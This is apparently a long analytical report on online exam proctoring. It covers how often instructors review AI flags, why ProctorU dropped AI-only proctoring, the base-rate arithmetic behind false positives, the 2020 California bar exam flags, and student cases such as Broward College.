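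Other instructors never intended to review many recordings, because they bought the software as a deterrent. The faculty at Boulder thought its greater effect was to discourage students who were undecided about cheating. One instructor at George Washington University pointed out that students who log in through the proctoring system believe someone is monitoring them even when the monitoring is off. If the purpose is deterrence, a recording serves it even if no one reviews it.

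McFarland disputed this, arguing that students soon work out that a teacher who returns scores the next morning can't have watched all the videos, and that the recordings then stop deterring them. His argument is plausible, but his company sells human review and so benefits from it. Neither he nor the Boulder faculty tested it, though they could easily have done so by telling some classes truthfully how many recordings their instructor watches. Deterrence might also explain why an instructor doesn't look for cheating, but it doesn't justify acting on a flag that nobody has checked.

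*An exploration of instructors' perceptions about online proctoring* (2023) surveyed a larger group of 158 instructors at a variety of institutions, 118 of whom answered an open question about their experiences. They reported benefits for some instructors and students, and concerns about privacy, test anxiety and discriminatory practices. The abstract gives no figure for how often they reviewed flags.

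The best evidence on how often instructors review flagged recordings still comes from ProctorU's data and the Iowa audit, both more than five years old. The surveys make low rates easier to believe, because they show that some instructors lacked time or footage, or didn't expect a review to have any effect.

### Review work in 2026

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 online workshop where computing educators discussed how to assess students who have access to generative AI. Participants observed that remote proctoring had moved from a human watcher with a lockdown browser to recorded sessions with AI flagging and human review. Flagging should save reviewers from watching everything, but participants said the change had increased the review burden.

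A live proctor's work ends when the exam does, and the proctor usually works for a vendor. Recorded sessions have to be reviewed afterwards, and under an AI-only contract the reviewer works for the university. The total effort may therefore have fallen while the instructor's share went up. But Akbar and colleagues state that the workshop produced no measurements, and their report attributes no remarks to named participants. It is unclear how many of the 73 attendees shared this experience.

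Review time has been measured for a related task, checking programming coursework for AI use. The figures below are therefore a comparison, not evidence about exam recordings. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches the history of students' code for signs that a language model wrote it, such as techniques the course never taught or thirty new lines appearing within two minutes. Like a proctoring product, the software ranks students by a score and leaves the judgment to people.

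In a course at Purdue University in spring 2026, three staff members independently examined the 300 students with the highest overall scores, plus any student in the top 150 for a single assignment. The median review took about 1.5 minutes. Reviewers often recognised clearly suspicious cases in under a minute, but borderline cases took five minutes or more. Each reviewer spent about eight hours, and then the three met to agree on the results.

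The Purdue median is less than half of ProctorU's 3.6 minutes, but it isn't a good basis for an instructor's planning. Someone reading code can skim to the part that matters, while video and sound take time to play, and a reviewer who speeds up the recording may miss the whisper that caused the flag. The Purdue figure also covers only one reviewer. Three people looked at each student, so the staff time per student was closer to 4.5 minutes, plus the meeting.

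In an informal comparison, Racovan and colleagues found that reviewing a student's raw files without the tool took ten minutes or more. A screen that brought the relevant evidence together saved most of that work, but borderline cases were still slow to review. Proctoring vendors already offer timelines that jump to each flag, which should make a phone on the desk quick to review, though a case like Hanna's glance would still be slow.

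## Why did ProctorU stop selling AI-only proctoring in 2021?

ProctorU said it stopped because the product depended on instructors to review flags, and most of them didn't. That is probably true, but it isn't the whole explanation. By May 2021, US senators, digital rights groups and some universities were also putting pressure on the company. ProctorU could also offer customers who lost the cheaper product a more expensive one that it had sold since 2017.

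### The cheap option

ProctorU began as a live proctoring company. In September 2017 it launched ProctorU Auto, which recorded the exam and flagged suspicious behaviour for the customer to review afterwards. ProctorU (2017) called it the industry's most advanced automated proctoring. According to Campus Technology's *ProctorU Intros AI-Based Online Proctoring* (2017), the software used facial recognition, tracked eye movements and analysed sound, and instructors could also watch exams live.

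According to ProctorU's *The more you teach the more we learn*, customers had asked for something cheaper that could handle more exams. The company also claimed that the software got smarter with every exam and adapted to test-takers "just like humans do". In its December 2020 letter to the senators, however, ProctorU said it did not use test-taker data to train its machine learning algorithms. It is hard to see how software could learn from each exam without such data, so either the company had changed its practice by 2020 or its advertising had exaggerated.

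From the launch in 2017, customers could also pay for ProctorU's own staff to check the flags. Under "ProctorU Auto with Professional Review", certified proctors reviewed the flagged behaviour and confirmed breaches, which the launch announcement said would relieve instructors of the job. A third version added a live proctor who checked the candidate's identity at the start. So ProctorU already knew in 2017 that reviewing flags was a burden, and in 2021 it stopped selling the service without review by its staff.

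The version without staff review remained the cheapest, and by 2021 ProctorU was selling it as Record+. The pandemic had increased demand for every kind of proctoring. ProctorU had proctored about 4 million exams between 2008 and the launch of Auto, and it counted 4.4 million in 2020 alone. Customers were supposed to review the recordings for about 5% of the 2020 exams.

McFarland, the chief executive, later described AI-only proctoring as one of the "makeshift solutions" that people turned to when teaching suddenly moved online. That may explain why universities bought so much of it in 2020, but his company had launched its own version two and a half years before the pandemic and had not presented it as makeshift.

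### The announcement

On May 24, 2021, ProctorU announced that it would immediately stop selling services that only recorded an exam and flagged possible violations for the customer to review. It planned to move existing customers to human review by the 2021/22 academic year.

The first news coverage gave only the company's side. ProctorU had agreed to speak to Inside Higher Ed on the condition that the publication's reporter not ask anyone else for comment before that day. Jarrod Morgan, a ProctorU founder and its chief strategy officer, said the company hoped to spur change across the industry.

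ProctorU said that customers left most flagged sessions unreviewed, that the software made it easier to implicate innocent people, and that reviewing added to the workload of already overburdened instructors. The company's 11% review rate supported the first reason, and its nine-hour estimate supported the third. It also cited testing-industry guidance that recordings are not secure enough for high-security exams, but that guidance also covers recordings reviewed by trained staff, which ProctorU continued to sell.

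ProctorU gave examples of the unfairness but no numbers. The software might flag a barking dog or someone who kept rubbing their eyes. Morgan's example was a student who breaks the rule against talking by speaking to her four-year-old during the exam. A person watching the video would see at once that she wasn't cheating.

These flags harm the student only if somebody acts on them without watching the recording, and ProctorU did not report how often that happened. McFarland mentioned "high-profile incidents" in which teachers had wrongly accused students. In the article that Get Me Educated reposted, Shea Swauger, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver and a critic of proctoring, said some institutions used the software as a deterrent and rarely disciplined anyone over a flag. He said others didn't understand that the software was fallible and might act on its reports without reviewing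 them, but he didn't say how many institutions this described.

McFarland added that when institutions did check the recordings, they often did so incorrectly. Software can detect that someone is blowing their nose, he wrote, but it can't tell a student with an allergy from a cheat with chemistry notes in the tissue. People also struggle to tell the difference on video, and he argued that academics lack the training and time to do it well. He gave no figures for how often reviews were done incorrectly.

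### What replaced it

According to Higher Ed Dive, ProctorU's AI would still flag possible problems, but a trained proctor and one other person would have to verify the behaviour before the instructor received a report. Customers could choose that service or a live proctor. The institution still decided whether the student was guilty.

The accounts differ on how much the company's staff would watch. McFarland promised that a proctor would review every session or watch it live. eCampus News reported that an employee would review the sessions that the software had flagged. If eCampus News was right, nobody would look at a session without flags, and a student whose hidden notes the software missed would still not be caught.

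The company made its strongest claim later. According to Meazure Learning's *Humanizing the Exam Process from Start to Finish*, a trained proctor has reviewed every minute of every session since May 2021. That can't be literally true of the first few months, because ProctorU had given itself until the 2021/22 academic year to move existing customers off AI-only proctoring. It may well have been true afterwards, but the evidence comes from the company.

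McFarland's main evidence for the new service was that instructors received 85% fewer flagged incidents when a proctor was involved, though he didn't explain the calculation. ProctorU's *The Economical Solution to DETECT Proxy Testing, Cheating & Content Theft*, a sales sheet for Review+, gives figures that roughly agree. Review+ was the service with a live check at the start and staff review afterwards. According to the sheet, one exam in three needed a review because of suspicious behaviour, but only 7–9% of exams still needed the instructor's attention after ProctorU's staff had looked. That would mean 73–79% fewer exams reaching the instructor.

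These company figures show how many flags the staff removed, not whether they were right to remove them. They also don't show that the average instructor saved much time. If the software flagged 100 sessions under the old service, instructors would review about 11 of them, going by ProctorU's own rate. If the company's staff now cut those 100 to 15, a conscientious instructor would review all 15, slightly more than before. The benefit is that a trained person has also looked at the other 85, most of which nobody used to open.

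Amelia Vance of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, wanted to know how ProctorU trained the proctors who would make these judgments. The company had partly answered this in its letter to the senators. Proctors took a six-week course, at 40 hours a week, before their first live exam and had monthly training afterwards. They worked in proctoring centres around the world, where the company recorded them and banned phones. But EFF pointed out that the letter did not explain how the course taught proctors to tell a disability from an attempt to cheat, one of the hardest judgments they have to make in the new service.

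### What ProctorU stood to gain

ProctorU already sold human review at a higher price, so each customer it moved from the AI-only option would bring in more money. How much more is unclear, because Morgan said he had no information to release on pricing or on how many colleges used the AI-only option. He did say that the number was significant, out of about 1,500 clients. The option accounted for only about 5% of sessions in 2020, so many of those colleges were probably using it for only a few exams.

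That made it a fairly easy product to give up. If each of the roughly 220,000 sessions a year lasted an hour and one person watched it all at normal speed, the work would take about 110 full-time employees, or twice that if a second person also watched everything. The cost was manageable for a company that already ran proctoring centres for the other 95%. If customers left over the higher price, ProctorU would lose a small, cheap part of its business.

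Jodi Feeney of Respondus made much the same point less kindly. In the article that Get Me Educated reposted, she found it "a bit funny" that ProctorU had attacked automated proctoring as it stopped selling it, and she doubted the company had ever been committed to undercutting its lucrative human service. As a competitor she had a reason to be dismissive, but the exam counts support her view. According to EFF, ProctorU claimed to have proctored about 6.3 million exams during the pandemic, while Proctorio, whose main product was automated, reported 20 million.

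ProctorU was also under pressure from critics. The senators had written in late 2020, and the company faced a lawsuit over biometric data after a breach that affected nearly 500,000 users. In the same week as the announcement, the University of Michigan–Dearborn, where some engineering courses used ProctorU, went from discouraging remote proctoring to prohibiting it, according to *Amid Objections to Automated Proctoring, One Company Abandons the Practice*, an EdSurge article reposted by College Admissions News. Human review would not have won the university back, because its associate provost, Mitchel Sollenberger, objected mainly to the loss of privacy and also worried about students with crowded homes and unreliable internet.

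Morgan said that ProctorU had been discussing human oversight for a long time, and that the pandemic had made it undeniable that customers weren't using the services as intended. This explanation is consistent with the company's commercial interest. Instructors at Iowa who had to review Proctorio's alerts themselves also left most of them unreviewed, so the problem was not unique to ProctorU. ProctorU differed in that it could act on the problem without giving up its main product.

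### How people took the decision

EFF called the decision a good step and hoped other companies would follow, but was disappointed that ProctorU had sold the automated service for years first. Swauger called the move "ethics-washing". Albert Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, was glad to see the product go but didn't understand how ProctorU could defend remote proctoring at all. He preferred project-based assessment to high-stakes tests.

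McFarland predicted that faculty would pay more attention to a flag after a trained person had judged it, while EFF worried that they would check even less. Both could be right, because an instructor who receives three reports instead of twenty will probably open all three, but may be slower to disagree with them because a professional has already agreed with the flags. ProctorU could test this by publishing how many of its reports instructors open and how many they reject.

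Proctorio's spokesperson argued that live human proctors invade privacy more than software does. The argument serves Proctorio's interests, but it has some merit, and it also applies when staff review recordings. By ProctorU's own figures, two in three exams had nothing suspicious enough to need a review. If staff watch every session in full, a stranger watches those students in their homes too. The student with the four-year-old is better off because somebody will dismiss her flag, but a student who drew no flags gains much less.

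### The "confirmed breaches" of 2021

In April 2022 Meazure Learning (2022), ProctorU's owner, reported a "confirmed breach" in 6.6% of the about three million exams the company had proctored in 2021, up from 3.9% in 2020 and 0.48% in the 15 months before the pandemic. Ashley Norris, the chief compliance officer, described the breaches as "what we would call provable cheating".

The company defines a confirmed breach more cautiously, as an incident in which its trained proctors believe there is evidence that a test-taker broke the rules in a way that may have secured an unfair advantage. The school or exam body still decides whether it was misconduct, and the published rate doesn't measure how often they agreed with the proctors.

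In 2021, 68.7% of sessions began with "unpermitted resources", meaning that something in the room, such as a book left on the desk, was not allowed under the exam's rules. This rate is a poor sign of dishonesty. It covers items present before the exam started, which most people presumably put away when asked, and it was already 60.3% before the pandemic.

The cause of the large rise in confirmed breaches is uncertain. More people may have cheated. The pandemic also brought in courses and students that were new to remote exams, and the rules or the proctors' instructions may have changed. ProctorU's switch to human review could also have raised the rate, because staff began looking for breaches in the kind of sessions that nobody at the company had previously checked. But this effect was probably small. If 5% of the 2020 sessions had no proctor and so could not have a confirmed breach, the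 rate for the others would have been 4.1% instead of 3.9%, still far below 6.6%.

The company also compared universities with professional bodies, but its figures imply conflicting mixes of sessions. Confirmed breaches occurred in 7.2% of higher education sessions and 3.8% of professional ones, which gives the overall rate of 6.6% only if about 82% of sessions were in higher education. Unpermitted resources were present in 64.4% of higher education sessions and 69.6% of professional ones, which gives the overall rate of 68.7% only if about 83% of sessions were professional. The two measures may cover different sessions, since not every exam starts with a proctor checking the room. Or someone may have swapped the labels on the second pair, which would make the two calculations agree almost exactly. Until the company explains the discrepancy, it is safer not to conclude that candidates for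 professional exams had more forbidden items around them.

The figures also fit poorly with the company's advertising. In its undated Review+ sales sheet, the company promised that with a live proctor no more than 1% of exams would need the customer's attention. That is consistent with the pre-pandemic rate. At the 2021 rate, an instructor with 150 students would have about ten confirmed breaches to deal with.

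In 2021 ProctorU made over 30,000 reports to the University of Sydney. These led to 829 referrals and 364 findings of academic dishonesty, according to Academic Board figures obtained by Honi Soit, the university's student newspaper. At most 1.2% of the reports therefore ended in a finding, compared with 44% of the referrals. The low share of reports that ended in a finding is a good reason not to count ProctorU's reports as cases of cheating. It doesn't prove that ProctorU was unreliable, as Honi Soit, which opposes the software, claimed. The figures don't separate serious reports from minor ones, and the university's integrity office also thought that cheating was easy to hide from ProctorU.

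### Competitors, and the policy in 2026

ProctorU's competitors did not follow. Respondus kept selling automated proctoring, which Feeney said made up most online proctoring in higher education because it cost much less than human proctoring. Examity, which also sold live proctoring, kept an automated service without staff review. Examity (2020) described the standard version of this service as having "no formal human audit", with results going straight to the customer, and its *Automated Solutions* (2022) still listed "Automated" beside "Automated + Audit" a year after ProctorU's announcement.

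Automated proctoring is still sold as a way to ease faculty workload. In October 2026 UWorld (2026), which runs a learning platform for nursing schools, added Respondus Monitor and advertised it that way. ProctorU had dropped its automated product partly because it increased that workload. The two claims rest on different comparisons. Automated flags save time for an instructor who would otherwise watch the whole exam, but they add work for one who would otherwise leave the reviewing to a vendor's staff or not use proctoring at all.

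Meazure Learning later took over Examity, which had customers who were used to unreviewed sessions. It published a table matching Examity's services to its own. "Automated + Audit" became Record+, and the two services with a live proctor became Review+ and Live+. The table omits Examity's plain "Automated" service, and none of the three replacements leaves the review to the customer, which is what the 2021 policy would require.

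The clearest exception is the purchasing agreement for UK and Irish universities, which until April 2026 let a university do its own reviewing. This option may be left over from Examity's old service, since Examity's 2020 fact sheet is on the website of Chest, the body that negotiated the agreement. Chest gives no reason for the option.

Otherwise the policy seems to have held. Oklahoma State University's *Online Test Proctoring* covers only Record+ and Live+ for 2026–27, and Meazure Learning still promises that a trained person reviews both. But customers can't easily check this. An instructor who receives no report on a Record+ session can't tell from that alone whether a proctor watched the whole hour and found nothing or skipped through it in two minutes.

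## How many flagged candidates turn out to have broken the rules?

When the base rate is low, honest people can make up most of the flagged candidates, and a worked example shows by how much.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people take an exam and 2% of them cheat. The software flags 80% of the 200 cheaters and 10% of the 9,800 honest candidates. That makes 160 correct flags and 980 false positives, so only about 14% of the flagged candidates cheated. The table shows how that share changes when one of the other numbers does.

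| Change to the example | Cheats flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of flagged candidates who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Software flags every cheat | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| Software flags 1% of honest candidates instead of 10% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 10% of candidates cheat instead of 2% | 800 | 900 | 47% |

Detecting every cheat would barely raise the share of flagged candidates who broke the rules, because the software was already flagging most cheats. Cutting the false-positive rate would raise it far more, because that rate applies to the 9,800 honest candidates. An instructor who wants to know what a flag means should therefore ask the vendor how often the software flags honest students, which matters more than how much cheating it detects.

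The 62% figure is optimistic because it is based on the software still flagging 80% of cheats. A setting that doesn't flag most harmless glances will probably miss some dishonest ones too. If detection fell to 40%, cheats would make up 45% of the flagged candidates, and the software would miss 120 cheats instead of 40.

### The California bar exam of October 2020

Exam organisers rarely know how many candidates cheat, so they can rarely fill in this table for a real exam. The best-documented case is California's bar exam, which people must pass to practise law in the state. The pandemic forced California to hold it online for the first time, on October 5 and 6, 2020. According to the State Bar, 9,301 people sat the exam, 8,920 of them online.

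ExamSoft's software recorded candidates who took the California bar exam online. In December 2020, a State Bar official told the Committee of Bar Examiners that 3,190 of them had flagged videos, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. The State Bar sent 432 candidates notices under Chapter 6 of its rules, which covers exam conduct. By January 8, 2021, it had upheld 47 of the notices and had yet to decide six, according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

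| Stage | Candidates | Share of previous stage | Share of online candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat the exam online | 8,920 | | 100% |
| Flagged | 3,190 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Received a notice | 432 | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Notice upheld by January 8, 2021 | 47 | 10.9% | 0.5% |

The 47 upheld cases are 1.5% of the flagged candidates, or 1.7% if the State Bar later upheld all six undecided ones. The sources differ by three on the number of notices, which hardly affects the percentages. ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* also gives 432 notices, but counts 376 that the State Bar had not affirmed. Adding the 47 and the six gives 429, the total in Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021).

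State Bar spokeswoman Teresa Ruano explained the flag rate of more than one third by pointing to the novelty of the exam and the large, diverse group who took it. In Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020), she also noted that some candidates had food, drinks or digital clocks in the room, which a live proctor would have stopped before an in-person exam began. Many flags may therefore have been accurate reports of small infractions.

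The length of the exam probably mattered as well. It took 9.5 hours over two days, in sections of 60 to 90 minutes, and candidates had to keep their eyes in the camera's view throughout each one. If the software flagged an honest candidate in only 5% of sections, about 34% of honest candidates would be flagged at least once over eight sections. This calculation is too simple because it treats the sections as independent, when someone in a dim room might be flagged in all eight. Still, a false-positive rate that looks tolerable for Hanna's midterm can produce thousands of flags on a two-day exam.

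### ExamSoft's chain of review

Before the exam, the American Civil Liberties Union objected to ExamSoft's use of facial recognition. The State Bar of California (2020) replied that any issue the software flagged would go through at least four independent human reviews before a final determination. Proctors at ExamSoft's partner companies would do two, and State Bar reviewers would do at least two more. California's chief justice, Cantil-Sakauye (2020), gave law school deans the same assurance a few days before the exam.

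According to Bloomberg Tax, the candidate's computer uploads the encrypted recording after the exam, and an AI tool searches it for anomalies, such as the candidate leaving the room or a drink within view. A human proctor separately reviews the recording without knowing what the AI flagged, which Vos, ExamSoft's chief executive, said helps remove bias. If the findings differ, a second person reviews them, according to ExamSoft's letter to the senators, as quoted by EFF. The State Bar then does its own review and makes the decision.

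ExamSoft and the State Bar don't quite agree on which recordings the partner companies' proctors watched. Vos's account implies that a proctor reviews every recording, and an ExamSoft spokeswoman, Nici Sandberg, told The Markup (2020) the same. According to the State Bar's letter, the software's flag triggers the human review. The difference matters partly because a proctor who sees only flagged recordings isn't really blind to the software's judgment.

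It is also unclear at what stage of the review the 3,190 flags were counted. EFF asked why nearly all of them were dismissed if ExamSoft's human reviewers had examined each one carefully. The 3,190 may be the software's flags before any proctor had removed the obvious mistakes, and most news reports describe them as software flags. Alternatively, the proctors may have noted everything the rules forbade, even a cup of coffee, and left the State Bar to decide what mattered. In that case, they could have done their job properly and still passed on thousands of flags that were later dismissed.

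### From a notice to a finding

A Chapter 6 notice was an accusation, but the State Bar stressed that it was not a finding. Candidates had ten days to reply in writing. According to EFF, the notices contained only a short summary, such as "No audible sound was detected", and candidates could not see the video before replying.

Managers in the State Bar's admissions office then reviewed the videos again and upheld a notice only if they found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation. In US law, this standard requires a claim to be highly probable, which is stricter than the "more likely than not" test in most civil cases and looser than "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal trials. The State Bar of California's current *Guidelines Governing the Interpretation and Application of Chapter 6* keep the burden of proof on the State Bar.

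In the invented example, a flag alone makes it 14% likely that a candidate cheated, which would fail even the looser civil test. If the false-positive rate were only 1%, the likelihood would rise to 62%, which might pass the civil test but would still fall short of the "clear and convincing" standard. The State Bar needed corroborating evidence, and the recording was the obvious place to look.

Accounts differ on whether anyone at the State Bar reviewed the flagged files before sending the notices. Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the accused candidates, told ABA Journal that California issued the notices "without humans reviewing the flagged files" to speed up the process. A State Bar spokesperson told the same publication that staff had first reviewed the flagged videos. Sandberg, of ExamSoft, said that people at the company's clients review each file before making a decision.

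Joyce gave no source for her claim, and she had clients to defend, but some details are consistent with it. She and another defence lawyer, Megan Zavieh, said that some of the notices were unsigned and undated. One candidate received a notice because the software had judged him "not present" during exams that he completed, a mistake that anyone who played the recording should have spotted. The State Bar also dropped 87% of the notices within weeks.

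The State Bar's account also has support. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) reports that manual review of the footage reduced the cases from 3,190 to 432. The managers who later dropped most of the notices also had the candidates' replies and applied a strict standard of proof, so their decisions don't show that nobody had reviewed the footage earlier.

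Both accounts could be partly true if the first review was very quick. Watching 3,190 recordings of 9.5 hours each would take about 30,000 hours, or 76 people working full time for the ten weeks between the exam and December 18, when the State Bar had planned to finish. Unless it had that many reviewers, they could only have watched excerpts. The promise of four layers of review doesn't settle the dispute, because it covered final determinations, and notices went out before those.

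### What the 47 had done

An upheld notice did not necessarily mean the candidate had cheated. Ruano said the 47 included people who had left the camera's view or had an electronic device in the room. The State Bar calls these violations "indisputable", and candidates can't contest them at a hearing. The 47 also included people who had food or drinks in the room, a violation they could contest.

Under the current rules, revised in June 2025, penalties can be only loosely related to dishonesty. Having coffee in the exam room brings a warning the first time, but someone whose audio or video fails because the computer didn't meet the minimum requirements gets a zero for that session and a referral to the officials who assess applicants' moral character, with no hearing.

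Reginald Dulaney's case shows that a flag can be accurate but misleading. His laptop crashed during the first essay question, and he told ABA Journal that he had phoned for technical help during the exam. One call lasted 48 minutes and another two hours. In December the State Bar sent him a notice for using an electronic device. A reviewer watching the video would see him on the phone during a closed exam, but the evidence in his favour would be in ExamSoft's call records, which the reviewer would have to think to request.

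### Other bar exams

About 30,000 people in 20 jurisdictions took online bar exams that week, according to Coe (2020). California accused a much larger share of its candidates than the other states that gave figures, although the states didn't all count the same thing.

| State | Candidates | Cases the state pursued | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8,920 | 432 notices | 4.8% |
| Texas | 1,116 | Fewer than 20 notices | Under 1.8% |
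| Tennessee | 677 | 6 scores withheld | 0.9% |
| New York | 5,150 | 13 investigations | 0.3% |

Florida, which had 2,186 candidates, said only that the number was relatively small. Its staff reviewed every video the software flagged before the board decided which cases to pursue.

At New York's rate, California would have sent about 23 notices. The software is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because New York and Tennessee also used ExamSoft. ExamSoft said it shared "the basic parameters" for flagging with its clients and that they alone decided what counted as a violation. Greg Sarab, whose company Extegrity also makes bar exam software, suggested that some states may have ignored harmless behaviour, such as a glance off-screen, that others pursued. Zavieh's account supports him. She said that notices from in-person exams are often for something like looking at another candidate's paper,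 while her clients received theirs for allegedly looking outside the webcam's view.

New York may have screened its cases more strictly before calling them investigations, which would make California's upheld notices the fairer comparison, but the gap is still large. New York closed nine of its 13 cases without action, so at most four candidates (0.08%) could still have faced a finding, compared with the 0.5% whose notices were upheld in California.

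These numbers don't show which state's review was more accurate. New York may have spared hundreds of honest people a frightening letter, or it may have let some cheats through. Neither New York nor ExamSoft would say how many candidates the software had flagged there, so outsiders can't compare flagging in the two states. They also can't compare California's online exam with its earlier in-person ones, because the State Bar had typically kept the earlier figures confidential, according to Ruano.

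### "Cleared" and innocent

In late December, Bloomberg Law reported that the State Bar had cleared nearly 90% of the flagged candidates. Most of those cleared were the 2,758 people who never received a notice. The State Bar had decided not to pursue them, which doesn't establish that they did nothing wrong.

A dropped notice didn't prove that the candidate was honest. Managers had to drop a notice if the evidence was insufficient, so they would have dropped one against someone they thought 60% likely to have used hidden notes. That is the right outcome when a law licence is at stake, but it means a few of the 376 candidates whose notices the State Bar dropped may have cheated. EFF wrote that the vast majority of the 3,190 weren't cheating, which is almost certainly right, although the State Bar's figures can't prove it.

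The State Bar upheld a violation for 1.5% of flagged candidates, or about three in every 200. This doesn't mean that the software was wrong about 98.5% of all candidates, because it left 5,730 unflagged. If the 47 candidates with upheld violations were the only ones who broke a rule, the software wrongly flagged 3,143 of the other 8,873, a false-positive rate of 35%.

The 35% is the more reliable of the two figures because it depends less on the State Bar's leniency. If 500 of the flagged candidates had broken a rule, mostly by keeping a drink on the desk, and the State Bar had let nearly all of them go, the share of flags that were correct would rise from 1.5% to about 16%. The false-positive rate would fall only to 32%. An honest candidate therefore had roughly a one-in-three chance of being flagged, however strict the State Bar was.

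The figures also leave out any cheats the software didn't flag, so the 0.5% is a poor estimate of how many people cheated. If 2% of the online candidates cheated, as in the invented example, that would be about 178 people. Even if all 47 upheld cases involved real cheating, the process would have caught only about one in four. The 0.5% also isn't comparable with ProctorU's 6.6% rate of "confirmed breaches", which counts proctors' reports.

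The State Bar could have estimated the number of missed cheats by having staff watch a random sample of the 5,730 unflagged recordings. The sample would need to be large. At a base rate of 2%, 200 recordings would contain only about four cheats, and watching those 200 in full would take 1,900 hours. Figures from later exams would also help. The next exam, in February 2021, was again mostly online, but the State Bar of California's *Committee of Bar Examiners Notice and Agenda* (2021) listed the report on its security incidents for a closed session.

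## What happens when an instructor treats a flag as proof?

The State Bar of California needed clear and convincing evidence to uphold a notice. An instructor can act on much less because the instructor controls the grade. In the best-known case, at Broward College in Florida, the professor looked at the video, so the student was not punished on the basis of the flag alone.

### The Broward College case

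In February 2022, a teenager took an online biology exam at Broward College, a community college that used Honorlock. Kashmir Hill reported what followed in a New York Times article that year, *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm, and a Professor She Had Never Met*.

The professor emailed the student that Honorlock had flagged her and that the video showed her often looking down and away from the screen before answering. She would get a zero, and the matter would go to a dean. The student replied that she hadn't cheated and that looking down didn't show that she had.

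The clip the Times reviewed lasts 50 seconds. The student reads the first few questions and looks down after each one, without answering any. She could have been looking at a phone, notes or the table, and the video doesn't show which.

At a hearing, she told the professor and the dean that she looks down to think. The college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions", which is a different charge from cheating. The zero stood, and she received a warning on her record.

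In the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms linked to AI, the headline of *Incident 301* is that Honorlock's system "reportedly led" the college to accuse her. An automatic classification in the same entry lists AI as the main cause. This account leaves out the professor, who cited the video, and the hearing, where the student could explain herself. Critics of AI-only proctoring ask for both an instructor's review and a hearing, but neither could establish what she was looking at.

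### The TikTok case

In 2020 a student said on TikTok that her professor had taken away her exam grade before checking anything. According to the Daily Dot, she had earned a B on a difficult exam, and the professor changed it to a zero because a ProctorU recording showed her mouthing one of the questions. She said she was re-reading it to understand it better.

The student went to the dean of students, obtained the video from ProctorU and collected earlier assignments to show that a B was normal for her. The dean agreed that she had probably done nothing wrong but thought she would have to retake the exam. They then discovered that the professor, who hadn't reviewed the evidence, had already filed an academic infraction, which would have cost the student her scholarships. After the dean presented the evidence, the professor apologised and restored the B. The student expected the infraction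 to disappear from her record within a few days.

This is only her side of the story. The Daily Dot didn't know where she studied, and the professor's one recorded explanation, that other students had been cheating, also comes from her.

The proctoring product was Review+, which included review by ProctorU's staff, so one of them may have watched the student mouth the question and written it up. If so, the professor was trusting a person's report, which is the risk EFF saw in human review by vendors, rather than using AI as "the ultimate adjudicator", as the Daily Dot charged.

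### How looking down becomes evidence of cheating

An instructor who treats a flag as proof may go through steps that each look sensible. The instructor assumes that something about the session was suspicious because the software flagged the student, then opens the recording to find out what and sees the student looking down. Someone with hidden notes would also look down, so the recording seems to confirm the flag.

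An instructor who takes the recording as confirmation of the flag counts one observation twice. The software flagged the student because she looked down, so the recording was bound to show her looking down. It would show the same for any honest student correctly flagged for looking down.

The invented exam from the previous section can show how little the second look adds. The software flagged 160 cheats and 980 honest candidates. Suppose that it flagged all of them for looking down, but that 300 of the honest candidates had kept their eyes on the screen. Suppose also that the camera recorded a phone in the hands of 48 of the cheats and one of the honest candidates, who had forgotten to put it away.

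| What the instructor knows | Cheats who fit | Honest candidates who fit | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flagged the candidate | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| The recording shows the candidate looking down | 160 | 680 | 19% |
| The recording shows a phone in the candidate's hands | 48 | 1 | 98% |

Playing the clips is worth the time because it clears 300 people. But only about one in five of the remaining candidates cheated, and an instructor who has just watched a student look down repeatedly will probably think cheating is much more likely than that. A phone in the student's hand is far stronger evidence, because honest candidates often look down during an exam but seldom hold a phone.

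An instructor who treats the flag as proof also tends to discount the student's explanation. Once the instructor believes the recording has confirmed the flag, "I look down to think" sounds like an excuse. An honest student would say this, though a cheating student might well say it too, so it doesn't clear anyone. The instructor could instead ask whether the recording would look the same if the student were honest. If it would, the instructor needs other evidence before accusing the student.

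It would also help to know how often the other students looked down, which an instructor can't learn from flagged recordings alone. Playing five unflagged recordings at the same question would take a few minutes and might show that many students do it.

### How much the instructor watched

According to the student, the professor in the TikTok case acted without watching any of the video. An instructor who does this will miss even the errors that a few seconds of video would expose, such as a flag triggered by a dog's bark.

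An instructor who plays only the flagged clip will catch those errors but won't know what is normal for the student. Hanna's clip shows four seconds of looking left. The rest of the recording might show her looking left after almost every question, including the easy ones, which would suggest a habit. Or it might show her looking left only when a question needed a formula and then answering at once, which would look worse than the clip does. An instructor who watches only the clip could judge Hanna too harshly or too leniently.

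Watching the whole hour doesn't remove automation bias, because an instructor who knows about the flag can still see a pause or a quick answer as part of a pattern. An instructor could copy ExamSoft's blind review by asking a colleague to watch Hanna's recording and four unflagged ones, without saying which one the software flagged.

### Students who complained

The Ontario Ombudsman's *Please remain seated* describes a man studying online for a real estate certification. His college locked him out of his studies after accusing him of getting up during an exam. He denied this and said that the proctoring software had malfunctioned and taken him for an "imposter". The college acknowledged the error but officially cleared him of cheating only after the Ombudsman's review, when it also apologised and promised to review its relationship with the proctoring company.

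The accusation therefore remained after the flag that caused it was gone. An instructor who drops a case should check that the zero, the lockout and any note on the student's record are also removed, because each may need a separate decision.

In England and Wales, students can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Two of the complaints it upheld are relevant, although neither involved a proctoring flag. The Office's *AI and academic misconduct* concerns an essay that detection software had flagged as AI-written. A disciplinary panel compared the essay with the student's other work, decided the student had committed misconduct and gave the essay a mark of zero. The student objected that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which everyone had agreed was written without AI.

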